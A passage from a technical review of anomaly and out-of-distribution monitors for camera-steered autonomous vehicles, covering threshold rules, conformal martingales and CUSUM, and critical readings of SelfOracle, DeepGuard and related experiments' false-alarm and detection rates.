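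The threshold is set so that a share ε of this distribution lies above it, which gives about 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.065 for 1%. Setting it at the mean plus three standard deviations instead gives about 0.068. Under the Gamma distribution, nominal scores exceed this value about 0.56% of the time, four times as often as they would under a normal distribution.

The paper's notation for β is inconsistent. The density uses β as a rate, but the printed estimate, β = mean/α, is a scale, the reciprocal of a rate. With a mean of 0.038, the estimate gives a scale of 0.00255, equivalent to a rate of 392. A programmer who entered 392 as a scale would get a 1% threshold of almost 10,000, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

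The derivation assumes that each pixel's error is normally distributed with mean zero and its own variance, and arrives at a Gamma distribution for the sum of the squared errors. This result is exact only if the errors are independent and have equal variances. Here it is an approximation, because the variances can differ and the errors of neighbouring pixels are clearly correlated, since a badly rebuilt lane marking affects many pixels at once.

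The fitted shape, α = 15, is evidence that the errors are not independent. If the errors of an image's 39,600 values were independent with equal variances, α would be half that number, 19,800, and the scores would vary by less than 1% around their mean. Instead they vary by 26%, as if each image contained only 30 independent errors. Either correlated pixels or differences in difficulty between scenes could cause this.

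These departures matter most in the tail. If the pixel errors are jointly normal with mean zero, the score is a weighted sum of independent squared normal variables, even when the errors are correlated. The largest weight determines how quickly the tail shrinks. A Gamma distribution with the same mean and variance has a tail that shrinks faster unless all the weights are equal, so it underestimates the probability of very high nominal scores.

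The plots in Stocco and colleagues' technical report seem to show that the fitted distribution underestimates the largest errors. The measured errors reach about 0.12, while the corresponding fitted values stay below 0.10. According to the fit, a score of 0.12 should occur less than once in ten million frames, but the training set had only 124,638. The fit may be adequate at 5% or 1%, but its 1-in-10,000 threshold, about 0.086, is much less trustworthy.

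Stocco and colleagues take their false alarm rates in nominal driving as support for the Gamma distribution. For the VAE, the rate per window of 30 frames was 4.6% at a target of 5%, but only 0.2% at a target of 1%. Their sequence model raised almost no false alarms at either target. These rates are a weak test of the fit, because they fit the threshold to single frames but compare it with the average error over several frames, which varies less, and they count false alarms by window instead of by frame.

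Later work has reused the rule. *DeepGuard* (2021) applies it to another monitor of camera-steered driving, using a 2% false alarm rate as an example. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021) suggests letting the user choose the distribution that best fits the errors of a VAE. In one of its driving collision scenarios, the threshold was 35, hundreds of times the values above. Thresholds depend on how each monitor scales its inputs and sums its errors, so engineers cannot copy them from one monitor to another.

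### Extreme-value fits

Extreme-value theory describes only the upper tail. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, use the peaks-over-threshold method. They choose a preliminary level t, usually the 98% quantile, and collect the N scores above it out of n. They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, the amounts by which those scores exceed t. For a false alarm rate ε, the threshold is

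θ = t + (σ/γ) · [(εn/N)^(−γ) − 1]

where σ is the scale of the excesses and γ describes the tail. A positive γ means a heavy tail and a negative one means that scores have an upper limit. When γ = 0, the formula becomes θ = t + σ·ln(N/(εn)).

The theory holds for most common distributions if t is high enough and the scores are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. It gives a finite 1-in-10,000 threshold from 1,000 scores, but with considerable uncertainty. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 scores are above t = 0.061, and σ = 0.005. If γ = 0, the threshold is 0.087. With only 20 excesses, the standard error of γ is about 0.2, and the threshold would be 0.077 at γ = −0.2 and 0.108 at γ = 0.2.

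Siffer and colleagues generally calibrate on about 1,000 values. They tested their thresholds' accuracy at a 1-in-1,000 level on independent, normally distributed noise, which is easier than extrapolating from driving data. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) requires at least 30 excesses above the 98% quantile, which means at least 1,500 scores. Pasche and colleagues warn that the fitted quantile can be too low, so they recommend using the upper end of a confidence interval for it, which protects against false alarms but increases missed detections.

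Some methods adjust the threshold during operation. One of Siffer and colleagues' methods subtracts a moving average of recent normal values before applying the threshold. In a vehicle, this could hide a gradual hazard such as slowly thickening fog, which would raise the average along with the score. The spacecraft method limits changes to 5% per window, but at that rate the threshold could still double in 15 windows. A fixed threshold, recalibrated offline, is safer for a driving monitor.

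### Choosing by cost

With labelled failures, engineers can weigh missed detections against false alarms. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) assigns a loss to each and gives the example that an unnoticed collision might be 10 times as bad as a false alarm. With that ratio, a monitor that could compute the probability p of a collision should raise an alarm whenever 10p exceeds 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A reconstruction error is not a probability, so engineers need labelled data to estimate the expected loss at each threshold.

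In the earlier example of 10,000 frames, 100 of them OOD, lowering the threshold avoids 15 misses but adds 1,485 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If OOD frames were ten times rarer, a miss would have to be about 1,000 times as bad. A threshold chosen on a test set full of failures will therefore usually be too low for ordinary driving.

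Advani and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so they don't have to estimate how harmful each kind of error is. With thresholds chosen this way, three novelty monitors of the same mapping network flagged 15.9%, 29.1% and 49.6% of frames. J does not account for how common failures are, so maximising it can produce thresholds that would be unusable on the road. The failure labels also depend on a threshold. When the researchers raised the average map error above which a frame counts as failed from 0.3 to 0.75 metres, the share of failed frames fell from 80.4% to 13.8%.

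The threshold can also be chosen to limit missed detections. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) do this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* for a driver-warning system whose score is a predicted distance to other vehicles. They set the threshold by its rank among the scores of known unsafe situations. They need at least 20 such situations to keep the miss rate below 5%, and they find about 30 are enough to avoid excessive false alarms. A standard statistical bound with 95% confidence would require about 600.

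The method needs only a small sample because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee covers each dangerous situation on average, but failures to warn may still occur together. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who rarely meets more than one such situation, but less reassuring for the operator of a large fleet. Their method also requires future unsafe situations to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the guarantee does not extend to the unrecorded kinds of danger that an OOD monitor is largely meant to catch.

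Evidence on thresholds for controllers that read vehicle states is scarce. *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2021) used attack scenarios to tune an anomaly threshold for a cruise controller. The F1 score was highest, at about 0.4, for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25. The paper chose 0.15, though the best value varied between driving environments. The number itself is of little use for a trajectory controller because deliberate attacks differ from unfamiliar roads.

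### From readings to hours

At ten readings a second, a false alarm rate of 1% per reading means 360 alarmed readings per hour of nominal driving. The table applies this calculation to the Gamma distribution with shape 15 and rate 392, assuming the fit is correct.

| Rule | Threshold | False alarm rate per reading | Alarmed readings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the fitted distribution | 0.056 | 5% | 1,800 |
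| 1% of the fitted distribution | 0.065 | 1% | 360 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 0.068 | 0.56% | about 200 |
| 0.1% of the fitted distribution | 0.076 | 0.1% | 36 |
| 0.01% of the fitted distribution | 0.086 | 0.01% | 3.6 |

A single event can produce many alarmed readings. A shadow that raises the score above the threshold for two seconds produces 20 in a row, and if all false alarms lasted that long, 360 alarmed readings would make 18 events. The number of events depends on how the monitor smooths successive scores and on how long high scores last, which engineers have to measure on continuous drives.

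Stocco and colleagues' false-alarm rates per window can be converted to hourly counts in the same way. Their simulator ran at 10 to 13 frames a second, so an hour contains 1,200 to 1,560 windows of 30 frames. A rate of 4.6% corresponds to between 55 and 72 false alarms an hour, and 0.2% to two or three. They count a run of consecutive false alarms only once, so these figures are closer to counts of separate events than to counts of alarmed readings.

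Engineers could instead choose the threshold from an acceptable number of alarms. One alarmed reading per 100 hours requires a rate of about 1 in 3.6 million readings, far lower than an ordinary calibration set can support. Stricter thresholds also detect fewer anomalies. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026), which scores learned features instead of reconstructions, argues that a fleet operator has a limited "false alarm budget". One of its monitors detected 52.9% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate and 23.4% at 1%. Stocco and colleagues mention targets of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 in describing their method, but report results only for 5% and 1% because the monitor detected almost nothing at lower rates.

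### Thresholds for different speeds and roads

A single threshold controls the average false alarm rate, but the rate can vary widely between types of road. If a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% on motorways and 21% on country lanes, and the car spends 80% of its time on motorways and the rest on country lanes, the average is 5%. A driver who uses mainly country lanes would have a rate more than twice that.

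Separate thresholds for each speed range or road type would even out the rates. *ReAP* (2026) does something similar for tasks with a beginning and an end, using successful runs to calibrate a threshold for each moment or stage. Driving has no fixed sequence of stages, so speed and road type are more natural ways to divide it.

Each group then needs its own calibration data. A 1-in-1,000 threshold requires at least 999 scores, so four road types and five speed ranges would need almost 20,000, including at least 999 from the rarest combination. A higher threshold on country lanes would also miss more real problems there. The monitor must also identify which group applies. If it infers the road type from the same camera image it is checking, an unfamiliar image could make it select the wrong threshold. It would be safer to use speed from the wheel sensors or road type from a map.

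### Thresholds tuned on the test data

Many published results use a threshold that an engineer could not have chosen in advance. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) tries every possible threshold on the test data, reports the one with the highest F1 score and describes this as standard practice for time series. The aim is to compare anomaly scores independently of any threshold rule. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls the result an upper limit under perfect tuning. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) also uses labels to find its thresholds and acknowledges that it could not find them otherwise.

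Even a useless monitor can have a respectable F1 score at its best threshold. A monitor that raises an alarm on every frame detects every anomaly, and its precision equals the share of anomalous frames. Its F1 score is 0.67 if half the test frames are anomalous, but only 0.02 if 1% are. The F1 score at the best threshold can never be lower than the score from alarming on every frame, so a reader needs to know the share of anomalous frames before judging the result.

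A fair test fixes the threshold before anyone sees the test anomalies. Advani and colleagues chose every threshold on training data and used the validation data only for the final measurements. For a monitor calibrated on nominal driving, the report should state both the target false alarm rate and the rate measured on new nominal drives, because the difference shows whether the threshold rule worked.

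## How are successive readings combined into one alarm?

Even a well-chosen threshold produces too many alarms if every reading above it triggers one. At ten readings a second, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 readings means 36 false alarms an hour.

In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue that one wrong output seldom causes a hazard in a system with proper redundancy, but that errors lasting some time can. They recommend that monitors also look at a window of the recent past, but report results only for monitors that judge one image at a time. On 11,000 photographs of welds, those monitors caught 90% to 100% of the blurred or badly lit images, but 21% to 32% of their alarms were false.

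Waiting for more readings increases the detection delay, the time from the start of the abnormal condition to the alarm, and leaves less time for the fallback. At 20 m/s, a car travels 2 metres in every extra tenth of a second.

### Averages, counts and cumulative sums

Three simple rules combine the scores x₁, x₂, … into one alarm. The moving average raises an alarm when the mean of the last n scores is too high:

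A_t = (x_t + x_(t−1) + … + x_(t−n+1)) / n > θ_A

The "m of the last n" rule counts how many of the last n scores exceed the ordinary threshold θ and raises an alarm when the count reaches m. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) starts at S₀ = 0 and adds up the excess over an allowance δ:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − δ), with an alarm when S_t > τ

Engineers set δ between the usual nominal score and the score they want to detect, so that the sum keeps returning to zero in nominal driving.

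The table applies all three methods to the same made-up scores, multiplied by 1,000. As in the Gamma example, nominal scores average 38 and the 1% threshold is 65. Reading 3 is a flash of glare, and fog begins at reading 7.

| Reading | Score | Average of last 3 | Scores above 65 in last 3 | CUSUM (δ = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 55.7 | 1 | 40 |
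| 4 | 35 | 55.3 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | 40 | 55.0 | 1 | 15 |
| 6 | 38 | 37.7 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 58 | 45.3 | 0 | 11 |
| 8 | 62 | 52.7 | 0 | 23 |
| 9 | 66 | 62.0 | 1 | 39 |
| 10 | 70 | 66.0 | 2 | 59 |
| 11 | 64 | 66.7 | 2 | 73 |
| 12 | 72 | 68.7 | 2 | 95 |

The plain threshold raises a false alarm at reading 3 and detects the fog at reading 9. A moving average with a threshold of 60 raises no alarm for the glare and also detects the fog at reading 9. Its threshold can be lower because averages vary less than single scores. The "2 of the last 3" rule and a CUSUM with τ = 45 also raise no alarm for the glare, but they detect the fog at reading 10.

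CUSUM is the best of the three at detecting a weak but lasting change. If thin fog increased every score to 56, the other two rules would never raise an alarm, while the CUSUM total would grow by 6 per reading and pass 45 at the eighth. However, a single score above 95 can also trigger CUSUM, whereas the counting rule ignores a single outlier of any size.

All three rules work best when false alarms are independent. If each nominal reading had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least two of a given three would exceed it is only 0.03%. But a passing shadow raises many readings in a row, and "2 of the last 3" then only delays the false alarm by one reading. The rule can also reduce detection when each OOD reading is unlikely to exceed the threshold. If each has an independent 30% chance, only 22% of three-reading windows meet the rule, compared with 90%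 if each has an 80% chance.

### From scores to p-values

Conformal anomaly detection converts each score into a p-value, which measures how unusual the score is among nominal ones. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, set out the procedure. The monitor compares each new score x with the scores of the n calibration readings and computes

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ x, plus 1) / (n + 1)

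The added 1 counts the new score itself. If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. If the new reading is nominal and exchangeable with the calibration readings, the chance that p is 0.005 or less is at most 0.5%.

For a single reading, raising an alarm when p ≤ 1% is equivalent to using the quantile threshold. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites work that interprets the reconstruction-error threshold of an intrusion detector for a vehicle's internal data network in this way. P-values have the advantage of sharing the same scale. In nominal driving, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any autoencoder, so a run of small p-values is evidence of a change.

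### Betting on small p-values

A martingale test measures that evidence as the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that the p-values will be small. The capital starts at 1, and each reading multiplies it by a factor that depends on its p-value:

M_n = b·p₁^(b−1) × b·p₂^(b−1) × … × b·p_n^(b−1), with b between 0 and 1

With b = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.005 multiplies the capital by about 7.1, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If the p-values are evenly spread and independent, the average factor is exactly 1, so the capital is unlikely to grow large. A common variant averages M_n over all values of b, so that engineers do not have to choose one.

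Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use Ville's inequality to limit false alarms:

P(M_n ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the alarm sounds when the capital reaches c = 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. Three readings in a row with p = 0.005 would raise the capital from 1 to about 354 and trigger the alarm.

Although the bet is fair, the capital usually shrinks, because its average depends on rare large gains. With b = 0.5, the logarithm of the capital falls by about 0.19 per nominal reading. After 10 seconds at ten readings a second, the capital is typically about 4 billionths, and an alarm then takes 13 readings of p = 0.005 instead of 3. After an hour, the capital would be so small that an alarm would come too late to be useful.

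Vovk and colleagues therefore apply CUSUM to the martingale. Their version raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of c since any earlier reading, so past losses no longer delay the alarm. The guarantee is now that the average time to the first false alarm is at least c readings. To guarantee an average of 100 hours at ten readings a second, c has to be 3.6 million, and eight consecutive readings of p = 0.005 are enough to reach it.

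The detection delay depends heavily on the score. Vovk and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the data switched from white wines to red. With CUSUM, the median delay was 29 readings when the score was the distance to the nearest training example, and 88 to 721 when it was the absolute error of a prediction model. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that existing martingale tests do not achieve the shortest possible delay.

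These guarantees also depend on how the monitor computes its p-values. Vovk and colleagues compare each reading with all earlier ones, including those from the current run. A vehicle monitor would normally use a fixed calibration set, and Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that Ville's bound does not automatically hold in that case. If the set contains too few high scores, later p-values are too small, and the error compounds as readings are combined. A growing set solves this, but a lasting hazard can come to look normal as its readings join the set. In one of Vovk and colleagues' runs, the martingale stopped growing once red wines had become normal, and a vehicle monitor's martingale could likewise stop growing in persistent fog.

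### Consecutive readings are not exchangeable

Exchangeable readings are equally likely to occur in any order, but consecutive camera frames in driving closely resemble each other. One difficult stretch of road can therefore produce a long run of small p-values, and the martingale combines them as if they were independent evidence.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how badly this breaks the guarantee for monitors of forecasting models. They set the martingale's threshold so that at most 5% of runs should have a false alarm. In simulated data without any change, independent scores gave false alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 runs. When each score covered a window of 96 values and shared 95 of them with the previous one, 58 or 59 of 60 runs had false alarms. On real data, including weather and electricity records, the monitor raised an alarm in all 180 runs, compared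 with the 9 allowed by the 5% limit.

An autoencoder that reads the last two seconds at ten readings a second has the same problem, because successive windows share 19 of their 20 readings. Using only non-overlapping windows would help. In Han and colleagues' real data, keeping every 96th score cut the share of sequences with an alarm from 63–67% to 3–4%. But with non-overlapping two-second windows, a vehicle would get one new score every two seconds, so a rule that needed three high scores could take six seconds to raise an alarm. Even separate windows are related if they come from the same road in the same light.

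### Tests on emergency braking and steering

Feiyang Cai and Xenofon Koutsoukos produced the main early driving results for this approach in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They used the simulated emergency braking system in which a camera network estimates the distance to an obstacle. They trained on 8,160 images and calibrated on 2,040, with rain settings from 0 to 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. The rain stayed within that range in 108 test episodes and gradually rose above it in 92.

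They compared two detectors. One uses a VAE to draw N reconstructions of each frame, converts their errors into N p-values, combines these into a martingale and applies CUSUM to its logarithm. The other uses a one-class network trained to map nominal images close to a central point. It scores each frame by its squared distance from that point and combines the p-values of the last N frames into a martingale. The table gives the range of results for two alarm settings at each N.

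| Detector | N | False alarms, of 108 nominal episodes | Misses, of 92 OOD episodes | Average delay, frames | Median computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0–2 | 0 | 17.9–19.8 | 18.7 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18.7–19.3 | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 0–2 | 0 | 17.6–18.5 | 75.2 ms |
| One-class | 5 | 1–2 | 0 | 15.1–20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| One-class | 10 | 0–1 | 0 | 14.4–17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| One-class | 20 | 0–1 | 0 | 12.0–13.3 | 2.2 ms |

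At 20 frames a second, the delays are between 0.6 and just over 1 second. A car at the initial speed of 90 to 100 km/h covers 15 to 29 metres in that time. The delay is partly due to how slowly the rain increased. After 19 frames the rain setting had risen by only 2 to 10 points, so the alarm usually came when the rain was not much heavier than in training.

The one-class network was faster in both senses. The VAE with N = 20 took 75 milliseconds per frame on a desktop computer with a graphics card, too slow to keep up with frames arriving every 50 milliseconds.

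The low error counts are weaker evidence than they look. A typical episode lasted about seven seconds, so the 108 nominal episodes total less than 13 minutes of driving. With no false alarms in that time, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is still about 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for alarm settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames. They mention no separate episodes for this search, so they may have chosen the settings on the same episodes they used to count errors.

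The second test used a network that steers, accelerates and brakes from camera images. The attacks consisted of black lines painted on the simulated road to mislead the network. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 attacked episodes, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The study gives no false alarm count for ordinary driving with this network, and the calibration set had only 127 images.

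*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) extended the work to recorded driving on real roads. A network estimated changes in the car's heading from camera images taken at seven frames a second. Its training data came from one cloudy drive on a freeway, overpass and bridge. The test had 50 nominal episodes of 20 seconds and 50 OOD episodes from a sunny residential area. Neither detector raised a false alarm, and in the main comparison the VAE missed one OOD episode at one of its six settings. The VAE's average delay was 11 to 14 frames, or 1.5 to 1.9 seconds. This is a fairly easy test because the two environments differ in so many ways.

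The extension also weighted each pixel's error by its influence on the monitored network's output. In the braking test, the weighting lengthened the VAE's delay to 21–24 frames. Cai and Koutsoukos consider the later alarm more appropriate because the distance estimate was still accurate just after the rain passed the limit. With settings tuned to give no false alarms, the weighted VAE missed up to 2 of the 92 OOD episodes and the unweighted VAE missed up to 1.

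The 2022 paper corrects the 2020 version, which treated the VAE's N p-values as independent and uniformly distributed. They are neither, because they all come from the same frame. Suppose a nominal frame scores in the top tenth and all ten of its reconstructions have p = 0.1. With b = 0.5, the martingale reaches about 98, just short of the alarm threshold of 100, even though one nominal frame in ten would do the same. Drawing more reconstructions makes the score less random but adds no evidence about the road.

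CUSUM was therefore the main protection against false alarms. Without it, the VAE's martingale values for nominal and OOD frames overlapped by about 32%. CUSUM's settings came from trial and error, so the low false alarm counts are an experimental result that Ville's inequality does not guarantee. The p-value formula in both papers also omits the added 1, so a score above every calibration score has p = 0, which makes the martingale infinite unless the software sets a minimum p-value.

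### A less favourable re-test

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) compared the same VAE method with a new detector on simulated drives with artificial weather. The VAE's area under the ROC curve was 0.52 in fog, 0.53 in snow and 0.51 at night, hardly better than guessing. Its average delay was 33 windows in fog and 73 at night. The researchers were promoting their own detector and may have tuned the VAE less carefully than its inventors did. Still, these results suggest that the VAE's success in rain may not carry over to other weather.

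Their own detector alters a 16-frame window, for example by reversing the frames, and scores how badly a network identifies the alteration rather than how badly it reconstructs an image. This lets it detect a camera stuck on one image, which the VAE handled poorly. Each repeated frame looks ordinary, so no rule for combining single-frame scores can reliably reveal the fault.

Kaur and colleagues took one random window from each calibration drive to make the calibration scores independent. With 13 drives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/14, or about 7%. They reached lower values by combining 20 p-values, each from a different random alteration of the window being tested, with a formula that assumes the p-values are independent. That assumption is doubtful because all 20 come from the same window. They acknowledge that a guarantee for a sequence of inputs would require a new calibration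 set for every input, which is impractical in real time. When they used the same calibration set for every input, the false alarm rate they measured on videos of cars matched the target on average.

### Newer methods for dependent data

Some recent methods allow for dependence between readings and try to limit its effect on false alarms. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to past scores that resemble current conditions. The false alarm probability is then at most the target plus a penalty, which grows with how much swapping the new score with an old one would change the joint distribution of the scores. The size of this penalty is unknown in practice. On seven benchmarks, none of them about driving, the method reduced the average gap between target and actual false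 alarm rates from 3.8 to 2.5 percentage points with one forecasting model. Like a monitor with a growing calibration set, it risks missing a lasting fault, because it adapts quickly to a new abnormal state and stops raising alarms.

Treating a whole run as one case seems more suitable for vehicles. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, a 2026 study of robot controllers, calibrates its threshold on complete successful runs to limit the share of successful runs with any false alarm. This method requires the runs to be exchangeable but allows any dependence between readings within a run. A driving version could record the highest smoothed score from each of 99 nominal drives and raise an alarm only when a new drive's smoothed score exceeds all 99. On average, at most 1% of comparable new drives would then have a false alarm, but such a high threshold could miss many hazards. The drives would also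 need similar lengths, because a longer drive has more chances of a high score.

Calibration on whole runs can limit missed detections too. The monitor in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) predicts an aircraft's future state from its last three readings and compares the prediction with recorded unsafe flights. Its developers trained it on ten datasets of 50 unsafe runs each. On 500 test trajectories, its miss rate stayed below the intended limit. The monitor performed poorly when the developers replaced the prediction model with reconstruction by principal component analysis.

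## How often do monitors of camera-steered vehicles err?

Much of the published evidence on error rates goes back to a single experiment from 2020. Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle, a monitor that compares the reconstruction error of camera images with a threshold from a fitted Gamma distribution. Later studies reused their simulator, and some also their recordings, so the details of that experiment affect most of the figures that follow.

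### The SelfOracle experiment

Three networks steered the vehicles. DAVE-2 is the NVIDIA design of Bojarski and colleagues, Epoch is a simple convolutional network, and Chauffeur adds a recurrent part that uses features from the previous 100 images. They drove in a simulator from the online school Udacity, on circuits beside a lake, through a jungle and over a mountain. All their training images came from drives in sunny weather at speeds up to 30 mph (48 km/h).

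For the test, each network drove two laps of each circuit in eight conditions, which makes 72 simulations. The conditions were the familiar sunshine, a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each of these three kinds of weather. The researchers varied the intensity continuously over 60 seconds, so that rain, for example, ranged from 100 to 10,000 simulated drops per second. Whenever the car hit something or left the road, which happened 765 times, the simulator logged a misbehaviour and put the car back on the track at the next waypoint.

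The researchers labelled the recordings backwards from each misbehaviour. They excluded the last 50 frames, a little over four seconds, because an alarm that late would leave the car no time to react. The 30 frames before those, about three seconds, form the anomalous window, and an alarm there counts as a detection. Earlier windows of 30 frames count as normal. The researchers also excluded the 60 frames after each misbehaviour to give the car time to settle. A detection is thus an alarm roughly four to eight seconds before the crash. An alarm ten seconds before the crash counts as a false alarm, even if the same fog caused both.

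The main results cover 526 misbehaviours, presumably because the rest followed too soon after an earlier one. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the VAE detected 405 of them, or 77%. In altered light and weather it also raised 1,027 false alarms, or 11.9% of the normal windows counted, so its precision was only 28%. In sunshine the false alarm rate was 4.6%. With the threshold set for 1%, detection fell to 56% and the false alarm rate to 5.2% in altered conditions and 0.2% in sunshine. Precision rose only to 32%, because the monitor raised fewer correct alarms as well as fewer false ones.

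Precision also varied with how often each network crashed. The VAE detected 81% of misbehaviours on Chauffeur and 76% on DAVE-2, but its precision was 20% on Chauffeur and 33% on DAVE-2. Chauffeur drove better and crashed less often, so a smaller share of the VAE's alarms were correct.

The choice of reconstructor affected detection more than the areas under the ROC curve suggest. At the 5% setting, the autoencoder with one hidden layer detected 72% of misbehaviours, the deep autoencoder 56%, the sequence model 10% and the convolutional autoencoder 4%. The sequence model's scores ranked the windows well, with one of the highest areas under the curve (0.915), but its fitted threshold was far too high.

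The researchers wrote their own version of DeepRoad as a baseline, which compares each image with training images using features from a general-purpose image classifier. Their version detected 33% of misbehaviours with a false alarm rate of 9.7% in altered conditions. An autoencoder was clearly the better choice here, although DeepRoad's inventors might have tuned their method differently.

### What the rates mean in driving time

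In sunshine, the VAE raised roughly 55 false alarms an hour at the 5% setting and 2.4 at the 1% setting. The sunny test drives totaled only about three hours, so the lower figure is probably based on fewer than ten alarms.

The monitor's 28% precision in the simulator is a poor guide to its precision in ordinary use, because misbehaviours are much rarer on real roads than in simulated snow and darkness. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has one misbehaviour in every 100 hours and that the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates are the same as in the simulator. At the 5% setting, the monitor would detect 77% of misbehaviours but raise 5,500 false alarms for each misbehaviour, so about one alarm in 7,000 would be correct. At the 1% setting, about one in 430 would be.

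The 11.9% figure for altered conditions also includes only the first false alarm in a run. Stocco and colleagues drop the alarmed windows that follow because they assume that an alarm starts a recovery procedure. In their published counts, the convolutional autoencoder at the 1% setting, which never raised an alarm, has 16,242 normal windows in altered conditions, while the VAE at the 5% setting has 8,649. If the missing 7,593 windows all had scores above the threshold, as the rule implies, the VAE was in alarm for 53% of the safe driving in altered conditions, in runs that lasted 20 to 25 seconds on average. The same calculation gives 31% for the VAE at the 1% setting.

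Compared with those figures, alarms before 77% and 56% of misbehaviours look much less selective. The VAE's area under the ROC curve (0.924) must depend on the same counting rule, because the area under a curve that passes through 53% false alarms and 77% detection can be at most 0.88.

Many of these alarms correctly flagged unfamiliar images. For example, SelfOracle flagged light fog, which is OOD for a network trained in sunshine, but the car stayed on the road. The monitor was therefore better at detecting unfamiliar images than at predicting crashes, and its false alarm rate understates how well it detected them.

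### Up to six seconds of warning

The SelfOracle abstract reports warnings up to six seconds before a crash. When the researchers moved the anomalous window further from the crash, the area under the precision–recall curve hardly fell, even at 60 frames. This surprised them. They explain that the simulated weather changed smoothly, so images from six seconds before a crash already contained much of the rain or fog that later caused it. They advise treating the result with care.

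The long runs of alarms support the same conclusion, because a monitor that stays in alarm for 20 seconds of heavy rain will usually be in alarm six seconds before a crash in that rain, whether or not the images show any sign of that particular crash. The result is weak evidence about sudden hazards such as glare at a tunnel exit. At 30 mph a car covers about 80 metres in six seconds, so a monitor cannot give six seconds' warning of a hazard that appears 30 metres ahead.

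Later results for the same monitor support this reading. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested SelfOracle on faulty steering networks that drove in constant sunshine, so the weather could not worsen before a failure. The detection rate was 82% one second before the failure, 49% at two seconds and 41% at three.

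### DeepGuard

*DeepGuard* (2021) repeated the experiment in the same simulator and with the same three network designs, but with retrained networks and new recordings. At the 5% setting, its VAE detected 84% of misbehaviours on DAVE-2, 80% on Epoch and 94% on Chauffeur. Adding up the published counts gives a detection rate of 84% over 607 misbehaviours, a false alarm rate of 12.0% in altered conditions and a precision of 35%.

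The paper compares a 93% detection rate (94% after rounding) on its best network with 77% for SelfOracle, which is an average over three networks. On Chauffeur alone, SelfOracle detected 81%. The paper also copied SelfOracle's figures from the 2020 study, so the two monitors were not tested on the same drives. Slightly denser fog or a differently trained steering network could produce a gap of this size. The paper reports no false alarm rate for sunshine, although the researchers recorded sunny drives to measure it.

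*DeepGuard* tested the denoising autoencoder, which Stocco and colleagues had left to future work. In this simulator, the denoising autoencoder detected 78% of misbehaviours at the same 12.0% false alarm rate, slightly fewer than the VAE.

### Attention maps

An autoencoder that sees only the camera image knows nothing about the steering network. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, tried to fix this by monitoring which parts of the image influence the steering. If f(x) is the steering angle for image x, the derivative ∂f/∂x gives, for every pixel, how much a small change in that pixel would change the angle. These derivatives fluctuate sharply, so ThirdEye adds random noise to the image 20 times and averages the results:

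map(x) = (1/20) Σ ∂f(x + noiseᵢ)/∂x

In normal driving the map concentrates on the lane edges. Before a failure, it often spreads into the background.

ThirdEye scores each attention map by its average value, its average change since the previous frame, or the error of a VAE trained to reconstruct the maps of normal drives. With the third score, ThirdEye is still a reconstruction-based monitor, but it reconstructs attention maps instead of camera images. The printed formula for the change lets positive and negative differences cancel, so a shift of attention from road to sky could score zero. The software presumably takes absolute values, since the researchers then fit a Gamma distribution to the scores, which requires them to be positive.

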